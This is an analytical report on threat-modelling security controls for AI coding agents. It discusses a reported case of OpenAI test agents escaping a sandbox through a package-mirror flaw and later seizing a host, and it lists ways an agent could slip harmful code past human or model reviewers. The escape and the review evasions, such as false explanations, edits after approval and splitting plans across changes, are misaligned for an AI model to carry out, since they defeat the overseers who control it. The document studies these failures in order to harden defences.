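Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN both that OpenAI had not completely cut the sandbox off from the network and that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the mirror knew about the flaw (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*). These statements are compatible because the steps are joined by AND. The agents needed both an ability and a mirror with an internet connection, so removing either would have blocked the route. People who blame the models are saying that a capability assumption was false, while those who blame OpenAI's engineers are saying that the company should have relied on a configuration assumption instead.

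On that question the specialists have the better case, mainly because of the dates. In early May it was perhaps reasonable to be surprised that a model could find a new flaw in widely used software. By 6 July OpenAI had found a compromised mirror and reported an unknown flaw to the software's maker. It then rebuilt the mirror, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The environment's security now depended on the agents being unable to find another flaw, although they had just found one, and early on 8 July they were back on the internet.

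OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software, but the test environment was secure only if they weren't very good at it. Dawn Song, who helped to develop ExploitGym, has said that its evaluations are designed for sandboxes with tightly restricted network access, according to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews.

Still, "neglected standard security" is a little too strong. Plenty of companies use a package mirror as the only way out of a restricted network, and S5 would look normal in most design documents. The specialists were also judging with hindsight, as Origo acknowledges. Physical isolation is also burdensome, and Ji suggested that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in directly. A better criticism is that OpenAI applied a standard suited to ordinary software to models it was testing for their ability to attack software.

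Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes a plainer failure, in which OpenAI rebuilt the mirror without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a published flaw of this kind to take over the underlying machine. This attack was also separate from the Hugging Face break-in. By then, nobody had grounds to believe that the models could not use a published flaw.

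Neither diagnosis explains why the agents attempted any of this. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in later tests that used the software and instructions of its public products. Both findings are about propensity, which is not in the tree because the tree is built on the assumption that the agent will try.

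OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment. It now requires untrusted code from its models to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and another around the cluster of machines. On a tree like the one for S5, the second layer adds a step to each cut set that passes through the network. JFrog now advises customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach. A designer who follows that advice has to drop ¬A1 and look for a different denial on the mirror's branch.

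## Code-review designs and what they assume about author and reviewer

Every set of assumptions that the attack tree produced for S4 and S5 included the assumption that the agent cannot get harmful code past review. S1 also depends on review if the company keeps its permission settings in a repository. S3, which requires one human engineer to approve every change before merging, is therefore more important to the example design than its one-sentence description suggests.

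### A control whose strength is relative

A reviewer has to judge a change that the author wrote, often with the author's own explanation next to it, whereas a firewall rule blocks a connection however reasonable it looks. Review therefore stops harmful changes only while the reviewer is better at noticing harm than the author is at concealing it, so S3 fails once the agent conceals harm better than the engineer notices it.

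S5 also depends on the model's skill, but mirror software doesn't get tired. S3 can fail without any change in the model, because an engineer notices less at the end of a long day or in code they have never worked on.

In the five-slot form, one engineer's approval (C) keeps harmful changes off the main branch (O) only if the model cannot write harmful code that passes for ordinary work (K) well enough to get past this engineer (L), given the time, change size and number of tries the process allows (E). L is now another person's skill, rather than the difficulty of a flaw as it was for the mirror. Skill at concealing and skill at noticing have no common unit, so the practical measure is the share of harmful changes from a particular model that particular reviewers catch under particular conditions. A rate measured with last year's model, or with well-rested volunteers, may not apply to the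 company's engineers today.

The negation test gives five assumptions.

| S3 works only if the engineer... | It fails if the agent can... | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|
| understands the change | write code whose effects this engineer cannot follow | Human performance and capability |
| has time to read it | open more changes than the staff can read | Configuration if the company limits the number, otherwise propensity |
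| sees the whole of it | add something the engineer's screen doesn't show, or edit the change after approval | Configuration |
| does not take the author's word for what it does | write a false explanation that the engineer believes | Human performance and capability |
| recognises changes that are harmless alone but harmful together | spread a harmful plan over several changes | Human performance and capability |

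The row about time, like the denial-of-service threats to S1 and S2, involves no special ability. The row about seeing the whole change exposes a gap in S3's wording. Under S3, an engineer approves a change "before merging", but the agent can still write to its branch after approval. Unless the repository software cancels an approval whenever the change is edited, the agent can add code after the review without having to conceal it. An engineer could check this setting in a few minutes.

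The last row is harder to fix, because S3 applies to one change at a time. If two engineers each approve half of a harmful plan, both may have done their jobs properly.

### What reviewers notice in ordinary code

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them experienced programmers, to review a change of about 140 lines. The code managed employees' holidays and contained one of two security flaws. One was SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which a program passes a user's text straight into a database command. The other was a quantity the program never checked, so a negative number would benefit the user. Both flaws were fully visible in the code, and basic input checking would have fixed either.

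| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after a warning that the change contained a vulnerability | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

The gap between the columns matters for S3 because an author who wants to hide something can choose the kind of flaw. Familiarity seems to explain much of the gap, since most of the reviewers who found the SQL injection said it was common or that they had seen it before.

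The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, so the company's own engineers might do better. But the researchers had not disguised either flaw, and each participant reviewed only one change, without the fatigue of having already reviewed many that day. On balance, the figures probably make S3 look better than it is.

Asking reviewers to focus on security takes almost no effort, and in a later experiment with 150 participants it made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022, *Less is More*). A security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when tailored to the flaws in the change. In S3, the engineer is asked to approve changes but not to look for anything in particular.

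A company can also study its own past code reviews. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares vulnerabilities that Chromium OS reviewers identified with ones they missed. This comparison can show which changes a team reviews badly, but it can't include flaws that nobody has found yet.

### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-known recent case of a trusted author making a harmful change is the backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in XZ Utils, a set of Linux compression tools. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, depended on these tools, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

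The timeline in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) starts in late 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small fixes and improvements to a software project. Over the next two years, other people put sustained pressure on the project's lead maintainer, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer with permission to change the code directly. A backdoor went into a release in February 2024. Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered it about five weeks later.

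Jia Tan's record consisted mostly of real work. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight commits (saved changes to the code) with any malicious content, and finds that most of the other activity looked like normal open-source development. In June 2023, a contribution under a different name laid technical groundwork that the backdoor later used. A reviewer judging that contribution alone would have had little reason to reject it.

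The case is only partly relevant to S3, because Jia Tan could add changes without anybody else's approval. The main assumption that failed was that an author with a long record of good work would continue to do it. S3 does not officially rely on that assumption, but its reviewers may. An engineer who has approved 500 sound changes from the agent will probably read the next one less carefully, and the agent can build up such a record in weeks.

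After the xz backdoor, people in the field paid more attention to who writes software. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government summit on software supply chains stressed the importance of identifying the people involved and assessing how far to trust them. This helps less with an AI agent, because its service account keeps the reputation earned with one model after a new model replaces it.

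### What happens when output doubles

The best evidence on volume comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (a pull request is a proposed change that an author submits for review). By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times the level of early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

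| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The merge rate was essentially flat, according to He and colleagues. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored work with a bug fix than with a new feature.

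He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability. The results are even weaker evidence about S3, because people revert changes they have noticed are bad. If a harmful change is concealed well enough to pass review, it probably won't show up in the revert rate either, at least for a while.

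The fall in human review is more informative. By April 2026, about a third of pull requests at this company received no human review. A company with S3 in its design document could drift into the same position while the document still stated that an engineer approves every change. It is a configuration assumption that the repository software blocks merges without human approval, and somebody should check it more than once.

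Suppose that ten engineers at the example company each spend five hours a week on review, for a total of 3,000 minutes. Each change gets 20 minutes of review if the agent opens 150 a week, and 10 minutes if it opens 300. The changes may also get larger. At the company in the study, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. With those sizes, the review time per line would fall from 34 seconds to 10.

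Now suppose that a proper reading takes 15 minutes. The engineers can read 200 of the 300 changes properly, which leaves the company with four options:

- give each engineer seven and a half hours a week for review instead of five;
- limit the agent to 200 changes a week;
- let the queue grow by 100 changes a week;
- approve 100 changes a week without reading them properly.

Real organisations seem to move towards the last two. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, in which pull requests rose by 23% and the average time to review and merge them rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Waits also grew longer at the company He and colleagues studied, but it kept up mainly by letting work bypass human reviewers.

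We can estimate the effect on security by assuming that reviewers catch 65% of the harmful changes they read, the better detection rate from the 2021 experiment, and none of those they don't read. A harmful change then has a 35% chance of getting through if reviewers read every change. If reviewers read only two thirds of changes, they catch 65% × ⅔ ≈ 43% of harmful ones, so the chance rises to 57%. With three independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.43³, or about 92%.

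That last figure is based on the assumption that the agent faces no consequences for a failed attempt, which is close to how review normally works. An engineer who finds a flaw asks the author to correct it, since a deliberate flaw and an honest mistake look the same. S3 doesn't require anyone to count the rejections or check what they have in common.

Extra time would not guarantee that the engineer understands the change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They regard approval without comprehension as meaningless. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. If nobody could explain the work adequately, its development would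 stop.

An engineer who only checks that a change touches the right files will still stop some bad changes, so "meaningless" is too strong. But the audits would produce direct evidence for an assumption that companies now mostly take for granted. They would be weaker against concealment, because an engineer could explain a change's design and purpose very well and still not know about a line the agent hid in it.

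### When another model does the reviewing

A company that runs out of human reviewers may use a model instead. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

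If the company changed S3 in this way, it would depend on the reviewing model being skilled enough and on the two models not sharing blind spots, rather than on an engineer's attention. It would also need a reason to trust the reviewer, because analysts who treat the agent as an adversarial insider can't assume that a second copy of the same model is on the company's side.

Models are quickly getting better at reviewing code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,800 past code changes, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. On the open-source part of the test, the best reviewing agent in February 2026 named the bug among its top five comments in 47.7% of cases. By July, the best agent did so in 71.9% of cases, at about three dollars per review.

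Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company. One reason is that fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone (22.8%, against 46.1% in the open-source projects), so the reviewer needed more information about the rest of the system. The example company's code is private too. The agents also did worse on large changes, and they sometimes relied on a misleading description or comment. The bugs were all ordinary mistakes that developers had made and later corrected, so the scores don't measure how well an agent would detect deliberate harm.

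Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This is a good argument for adding a model to S3 while keeping the engineer, but the calculation combines what each found alone, and real reviewers influence one another. The same paper cites an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more of the severe ones, and did not save them time.

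A second model's value as a reviewer depends on how its skill compares with that of the model that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to two models and had each review both its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code, and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

| Author of the program | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
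|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Reviewing its own work did not help the stronger author, and review by the weaker model made its work worse. In S3 a reviewer only approves or rejects, so a weak reviewer could not damage a correct program in this way. But a company that uses its best model to write code and a cheaper one to review it has probably assigned the two roles the wrong way round.

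*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Two excellent models from one company are therefore a poor source of independent reviews. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a 52.2% overlap between the findings of different reviews by the same model, so a repeat review will often add findings, though some of these may be false alarms.

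These questions can apply even when the design requires a human. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. If the engineer in S3 asks a model what a change does and approves it based on the answer, S3 also depends on that model, although the document mentions only a person.

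### Tests, static analysis and a second approver

A defender of S3 would reply that any sensible company supplements a single reader with tests and static analysis (programs that search code for known kinds of flaw without running it), and can require a second approval. These measures reduce the dependence on the reviewer by different amounts.

Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check. Their value against a hostile agent depends heavily on who wrote them, because an agent that supplies tests with its change has no reason to include one that would expose it. Even an honest agent may write poor tests for its own code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which errors in checks written by language models were tightly clustered, while human errors were widely spread. Tests written by people are better if the agent cannot alter them, but S1 lets the agent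 read them.

Static analysis applies the same rules to the 300th change as to the first. It probably helps most with well-known flaws such as SQL injection, which human reviewers were already fairly good at spotting. It is less likely to catch violations of company-specific rules, such as a ban on booking a negative number of holidays. The agent may also be able to run the same analysis before it submits a change, so a clean result is weak evidence that a malicious agent's change is safe.

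A second approver would have addressed the main weakness in the xz case. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends review by several parties so that no project depends on one trusted maintainer. A second approver does less to make up for reviewers' limited skill. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 65% of harmful changes, both will miss about 12% of them, and that share rises to 62% if each catches only 21%. An earlier study, summarised in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), suggested that manual review might be impractical because finding one vulnerability could take several reviewers.

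Requiring two approvals also doubles the review work. With 300 changes a week and the same ten engineers, each reviewer would have five minutes per change, and each might count on the other to be careful.

The company would probably gain more by reducing what review has to catch. He et al. advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer. The example company could also decide which changes the agent may never propose, and move its permission settings, alert rules and deployment scripts to a repository where the agent has no branch. S1 would then no longer depend on S3, and an engineer could confirm this by checking the account's permissions. For the code that the agent needs to change, the company could limit the number and size of its proposals. A limit of 150 changes a week, each no longer than 35 lines, would again give the ten engineers 20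 minutes per change.

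## The assumption register

The analysis of the example design has produced about twenty assumptions, spread across a STRIDE table, an attack tree and a list of things an engineer might miss. None has an owner, and nothing will prompt anyone to review them if the company installs a better model. An assumption register is a maintained table that lists each assumption with its owner, its review date, the control it supports and the evidence for it.

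Writing assumptions down is established practice. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, for groups that write web standards, covers documenting assumptions alongside threats and responses. Tufts University says a threat model usually includes assumptions that people can check or challenge later as threats change. The register described here also records evidence about the model's abilities, and that combination is not a published standard.

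### What each entry contains

Shostack's 2014 book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* has a simple template in which the team records, for each assumption, the impact if it is wrong, whom to ask about it and who will follow up. Shostack also tells teams to file threats as bugs, in the same tracker as other faults, and to check those bugs before the product ships.

Tracking an assumption as a bug works well when somebody can settle it. If a team assumes that the data centre blocks incoming connections, they can ask the network engineers, get an answer and close the bug. With a capability assumption there may be nobody to ask, because no one knows what a model can do until they test it. The answer also expires when the company changes the model, so the entry has to stay open for as long as the control is in use.

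| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Source sentence | The sentence of the design that depends on the assumption |
| Control | The measure in that sentence |
| Objective | What the control should achieve, written as an outcome |
| Failure condition | The circumstances in which the control stops achieving it |
| Kind | Capability, propensity, configuration or human performance |
| Capability and level | What the model must be unable to do, how hard a version of it, and under what conditions |
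| Supporting evaluation | The specific test or check, with its date and the model version |
| Confidence | High, medium or low, with a reason |
| Consequence if false | What could happen next, allowing for any controls that remain |
| Owner | One person who keeps the entry current |
| Review date | The latest date for looking at the entry again |
| Early-review event | Something that forces a review before that date |

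The consequence and owner fields are already in Shostack's template. Most of the register's other fields are there because the evidence is about a model that will change.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) ties every rating to a fixed snapshot of the software and a numbered version of the scoring rules, so that another assessor can reproduce it. The framework rates controls rather than models, but the practice is worth copying, because a record such as "The model failed our exploit test" is nearly useless a year later if nobody recorded which model and which test.

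The entry should also state what the evidence leaves open. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes attaching a limitation to every claim that an agent's records support. A record of an approval, for example, can show that somebody approved a change, but not that they understood all its consequences. A company that cited its approval records as evidence for S3 would need that limitation in the same cell. (The proposal is conceptual, and Brömme did not test it on a working system.)

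### Three precedents

The Common Criteria are an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate security products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor describes the product's security in a document called a security target. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) outlines this document, which first defines the security problem in terms of threats, organisational policies and assumptions. It then sets objectives, some for the product and some for the environment in which the customer runs it, and gives a rationale for them. The rationale is the part to copy, because it lets a reader trace an assumption to the related objective.

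The standard treats assumptions differently from a register, though. Its assumptions describe the customer's environment, and evaluators take them as true without testing them. Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* notes that administrators are typically "assumed to adhere at all times" to the policies in the security target, which is the opposite of the adversarial-insider stance. If a company gave an AI agent an administrator's account, it would be applying a propensity assumption written about people to a model.

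Evaluators under the Common Criteria also rate the attacker a product can resist. They add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment that an attack needs. These factors closely match the level and conditions in a capability assumption. The point values apply less well to AI, because they reflect what is scarce among human attackers. For instance, several experts score more than one expert, but a company running a skilled agent can get the equivalent of several experts by starting more copies.

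The second precedent comes from strategic planning. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book by James Dewar, is about surprises that happen because an assumption fails, including assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar's method has five steps:

1. List the assumptions in a plan.
2. Pick out the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Define signposts.
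4. Plan shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

*Assumption-Based Planning*, by thelaterallens, describes an assumption as load-bearing if its negation would significantly change the plan, which is close to the negation test. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false. Mind Tools defines a signpost as a warning sign for monitoring an assumption, and the early-review event is modelled on this.

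Dewar also connects signposts with warning times. If the company needed two weeks to put a firewall between the mirror and the internet, an alert that the agent had reached the internet would come two weeks too late to be a signpost for S5. A published test of similar models would be a better signpost, though it may not give much notice either. The ExploitGym paper appeared 15 days before OpenAI's agents first got out through a mirror.

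The third precedent is SecureDrop, software that news organisations run to receive documents from anonymous sources. Its developers publish the assumptions in its threat model, grouped by subject: the source, the administrators and journalists, their computers, the organisation that hosts the system, and the world in general. One assumption in the last group is that the Tor anonymity network works as intended. The developers also describe what an attacker could achieve by taking over each part of the system. A newspaper can therefore compare the assumptions with its own circumstances before any source depends on them.

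The example company should share its register with the people who rely on the controls, but take more care over where it stores the register. S1 lets the agent read all repositories, so a register stored in one of them would give a hostile agent a ranked list of the design's weakest points.

### Five entries for the example design

Suppose the company fills in its register in June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident becomes public. The dates and test results are invented, and a real register would name people instead of job titles.

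| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
| Control | Service account's permissions | Permission check on the credential store | One engineer's approval | No route from the containers | Mirror as the only way out |
| Objective | The agent gains no access beyond its own account | The agent does not obtain deployment credentials | Harmful changes stay off the main branch | The agent does not reach the internet through the host | The agent does not reach the internet through the mirror |
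| Failure condition | A repository contains a working password or key | The agent gets past the check through a flaw in the store's software | An engineer approves a harmful change | The agent leaves its container and the host's network rules are open | The agent finds a flaw in the mirror and exploits it |
| Kind | Configuration | Capability | Capability and human performance | Configuration | Capability |
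| Capability and level | None, as any coding model can search text | Finding and exploiting an unpublished flaw, with no limit on time or copies | Disguising harmful code so well that these engineers approve more than one such change in ten | None, if a firewall outside the host enforces the rules | Finding an unpublished flaw, with no limit on time or copies |
| Supporting evaluation | Search of all repositories and their history, 1 June | Unsupported | Exercise in March with the previous model: engineers caught 19 of 20 planted changes | Attempts to connect from every host, 3 June | Unsupported |
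| Confidence | Medium: the search may miss unusual formats | Low: no test | Low: older model, and the engineers knew about the exercise | High: direct and recent | Low: no test |
| Consequence if false | Access to whatever the password opens | The agent could put its own release live | Harmful code runs on customer-facing machines | Internet access, if the agent can also leave its container | Internet access, if the agent can also exploit the flaw |
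| Owner | Repository lead | Release manager | Head of engineering | Network lead | Network lead |
| Review date | 1 July | 1 July | 1 September | 1 September | 1 July |
| Early-review event | A password turns up in any repository | New model, or a published flaw in the store | New model, or more than 150 changes a week | Any change to a host's network connections | New model, or a report that an AI model has broken into similar software |

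Entries 3, 4 and 5 together form one of the four sets of assumptions that the attack tree produced for keeping the agent off the internet. On the mirror's branch, the company chose to assume that the model can't find a flaw, because the ExploitGym results had made it hard to claim that a model couldn't exploit one.

The two configuration entries have good evidence, and the two that depend only on the model have none. This pattern is probably common, since companies have had tools for checking firewall rules for decades.

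A register can look complete simply because nobody sees what is missing from it. Brömme suggests a measure for a similar problem with agents' logs, the share of expected events that somebody has actually observed:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of expected events and M the number observed. N has to come from an independent source, such as a workflow specification. Counting N from the log would leave out the missing events, so coverage would always look perfect. For the register, N can be the number of sentences in the security design. Five of the six sentences have an entry and S6 does not, so C is 5/6. If N is instead the number of assumptions found so far, which is twenty or so, coverage is only about a quarter.

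### Splitting, ranking and unsupported entries

The first draft of an entry is often too broad. For example, "The agent cannot get out of the segment" covers escape through the mirror, through the host and through code that runs elsewhere after review. The team should split an assumption if one part could be false while another stays true, and the parts need different evidence or owners. An entry that uses a word like "isolated" or "secure" usually combines several assumptions.

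Splitting an assumption into parts also corrects overconfidence. If an assumption has five independent parts, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone who sees only the combined sentence could easily rate their confidence in it as "high".

Parts joined by "or" need different treatment because only one of them has to be true. Entry 5 therefore records only the claim the company relies on, which is that the model cannot find a flaw. Entry 3 combines two kinds of assumption but should stay whole, because a single exercise tests both.

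When an entry has no evidence, its evaluation cell must read "unsupported", and the entry must stay in the register. An empty cell looks like unfinished paperwork. Deleting the row is worse, because the register then shows fewer unsupported assumptions while the design still depends on this one. Owners may also fill the cell with whatever evidence is at hand, such as the good reputation of the mirror's maker, which supports only a trust assumption. A record of no incidents is also weak evidence unless somebody would have noticed an incident.

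An assumption marked "unsupported" may still be true. A manager may accept it, and the register should then show who accepted it and when. The entry stays in the register until the design no longer depends on the assumption. The company could remove entry 5 if it put a firewall beyond the mirror and relied on that instead, but the firewall would need its own entry.

To decide what to work on first, the team can score each entry from 1 to 3 on two scales, consequence and weakness of evidence. On the evidence scale, 1 means the assumption has been tested directly and recently, 2 means the test was old or indirect, and 3 means there was no test. The two scales roughly match Dewar's terms "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". Entries 2 and 5 get 3 on both scales, and entry 3 gets 3 for consequence and 2 for evidence. Entries 1 and 4 come last, with perhaps 2 for consequence and 1 for evidence. Adding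 up the scores across the register would be a mistake, because they are not probabilities and only set the order of work.

A manager who sees only a total score can miss serious risks that haven't changed. When Huang and colleagues set a group of controls to the strongest rating in their assessments of five open-source AI projects, the overall scores improved. KServe's total, for example, fell from 198 to 184, where lower is better. But the worst-rated attack techniques stayed as feasible as before, because they depended on controls outside the group.

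Neither rule helps with an assumption that nobody thought of. OpenAI's September guidelines for AI training include a heading on the completeness of residual risks. In response, thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he continues "to worry about the enumeration pattern", and the same worry applies to any register.

### When an entry turns out to be false

In July 2026 Hugging Face announces the break-in, and reports follow that OpenAI's agents got out through a package mirror. Entry 5 lists this as an event that triggers an early review, so the network lead compares the company's model with OpenAI's and concludes that the company's model could probably get out the same way. Changing the cell to "false" is easy, but most of the people who need to know are not on the network team.

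Some of them may not realise that they depend on the mirror. Whoever let the agent read all repositories may have agreed because it couldn't send the code anywhere. S1 doesn't mention S5, yet the case for S1 is now much weaker. The register therefore also needs a "relied on by" field listing the people and decisions that depend on the assumption. When an entry becomes false, the owner notifies everyone in that field, and each must restrict the agent, switch to a different assumption or accept the risk in writing.

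People ignore notifications, so if somebody on the list doesn't reply within, say, a day, the agent should lose the access in question by default until they do. OpenAI's September guidelines have a similar rule for alerts. A training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The guidelines also call for a way to identify everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as generating data or scoring other models, which is the same idea as "relied on by".

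OpenAI had already tightened several security measures after a finding about one model's capabilities. On 7 August it determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then extended a monitoring requirement from training and evaluations with tools to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also placed Astra work under the strictest security controls and kept a significant number of workloads paused until engineers had moved them to upgraded environments. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

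This went much better than the response to the alert of 27 June, after which the test continued. A finding about the model changed the rules for teams that had not made the finding, and work that didn't meet the new rules stopped by default. The comparison still flatters the register, because OpenAI acted after a serious incident and with the attention of its senior managers, while an entry in an ordinary company's register would have to prompt action without either.

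New evidence can also come from everyday use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. An early-review event limited to new models and published research would have missed them, so most capability entries should also list "unexpected behaviour in use" as a trigger.

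### Whether anybody has to keep one

No current rule or developer commitment appears to require a list of the capability assumptions behind each security control. Some come fairly close.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to report why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. A condition such as "the model can exploit unpublished flaws in our sandbox" would amount to a capability assumption. But the Code does not require developers to consider each control separately, so they could satisfy it with a few general conditions.

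OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal ones that might get around oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months and revise them if further training changes what a model can do. These terms correspond to the register's review date and early-review event, but they apply to a whole report.

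Safety cases come closer to the register's form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that these structured arguments have a history in safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an aspiration. Its guidelines include pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and ask why, and this could well reveal hidden assumptions. However, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

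By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. Outside assessors are now testing some related claims. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, will assess:

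- training did not reward subversion;
- strong evaluations do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first three concern propensity. The fourth depends partly on a capability assumption, that a model cannot plan subversion without leaving reasoning that a monitor can recognise. That assumption would make a good register entry if it were written out in five slots, with a level and conditions.

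All of these texts concern companies that develop frontier models. If the example company only runs a model that somebody else developed, it probably has no duty under any of them and would keep the register for its own benefit. It would need its supplier's help, or its own tests, to replace the word "unsupported" in entries 2 and 5.

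## From failure condition to named capability and supporting evaluation

Entries 2 and 5 of the example register are marked "unsupported" where they should have a test result. Before the company can fill the gap with a score from a cybersecurity benchmark, it has to explain why that score is evidence about a credential store or a package mirror. The explanation goes in steps from the control's failure condition to the test, and writing out each step lets a reader object to a particular one.

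### The inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out most of these steps for a different purpose in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They wanted a developer to be able to argue that a model is safe to release, even with no safeguards, because it is too weak at cyberattacks to matter. They call this an inability argument, and it has three stages.

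1. From the objective, "no unacceptable cyber risk", the developer derives risk models. Each consists of an attacker, a type of harm and a target, such as a data analyst with no security training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, on which performance should rise and fall with the ability in question. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant has to retrieve a string of text hidden in a target system.
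3. The developer runs the tasks and compares the scores with what human attackers of different skill levels would achieve.

Each stage also needs side-claims, such as the claim that the tasks represent real conditions, and most of these need their own evidence. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on.

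Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a model that cannot manage an easy attack is unlikely to manage a hard one. Failure on a task easier than the real attack is therefore strong evidence for the assumption that the model lacks a capability, while success only removes that evidence. If the task is harder than the real attack, success is strong evidence against the assumption, and failure only means that this evidence is absent.

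Their argument starts from everything a model might do to the world, but a security design needs an argument that starts from a single control. Joining the two in this way is not a published standard.

### The trace in eight steps

For S5, the steps look like this.

| Step | S5 |
|---|---|
| 1. Failure condition | The agent finds a flaw in the mirror and exploits it |
| 2. Action required of the model | Find a flaw that opens a way through the company's mirror |
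| 3. Named capability | Finding unknown flaws in package servers |
| 4. Measurable level | A flaw that existing scanning tools miss, in fully updated software, within 100 million tokens |
| 5. Task | Find such a flaw in up-to-date copies of several package servers |
| 6. Test settings | The tools, source code and notes the agent would have, with the model's refusals switched off |
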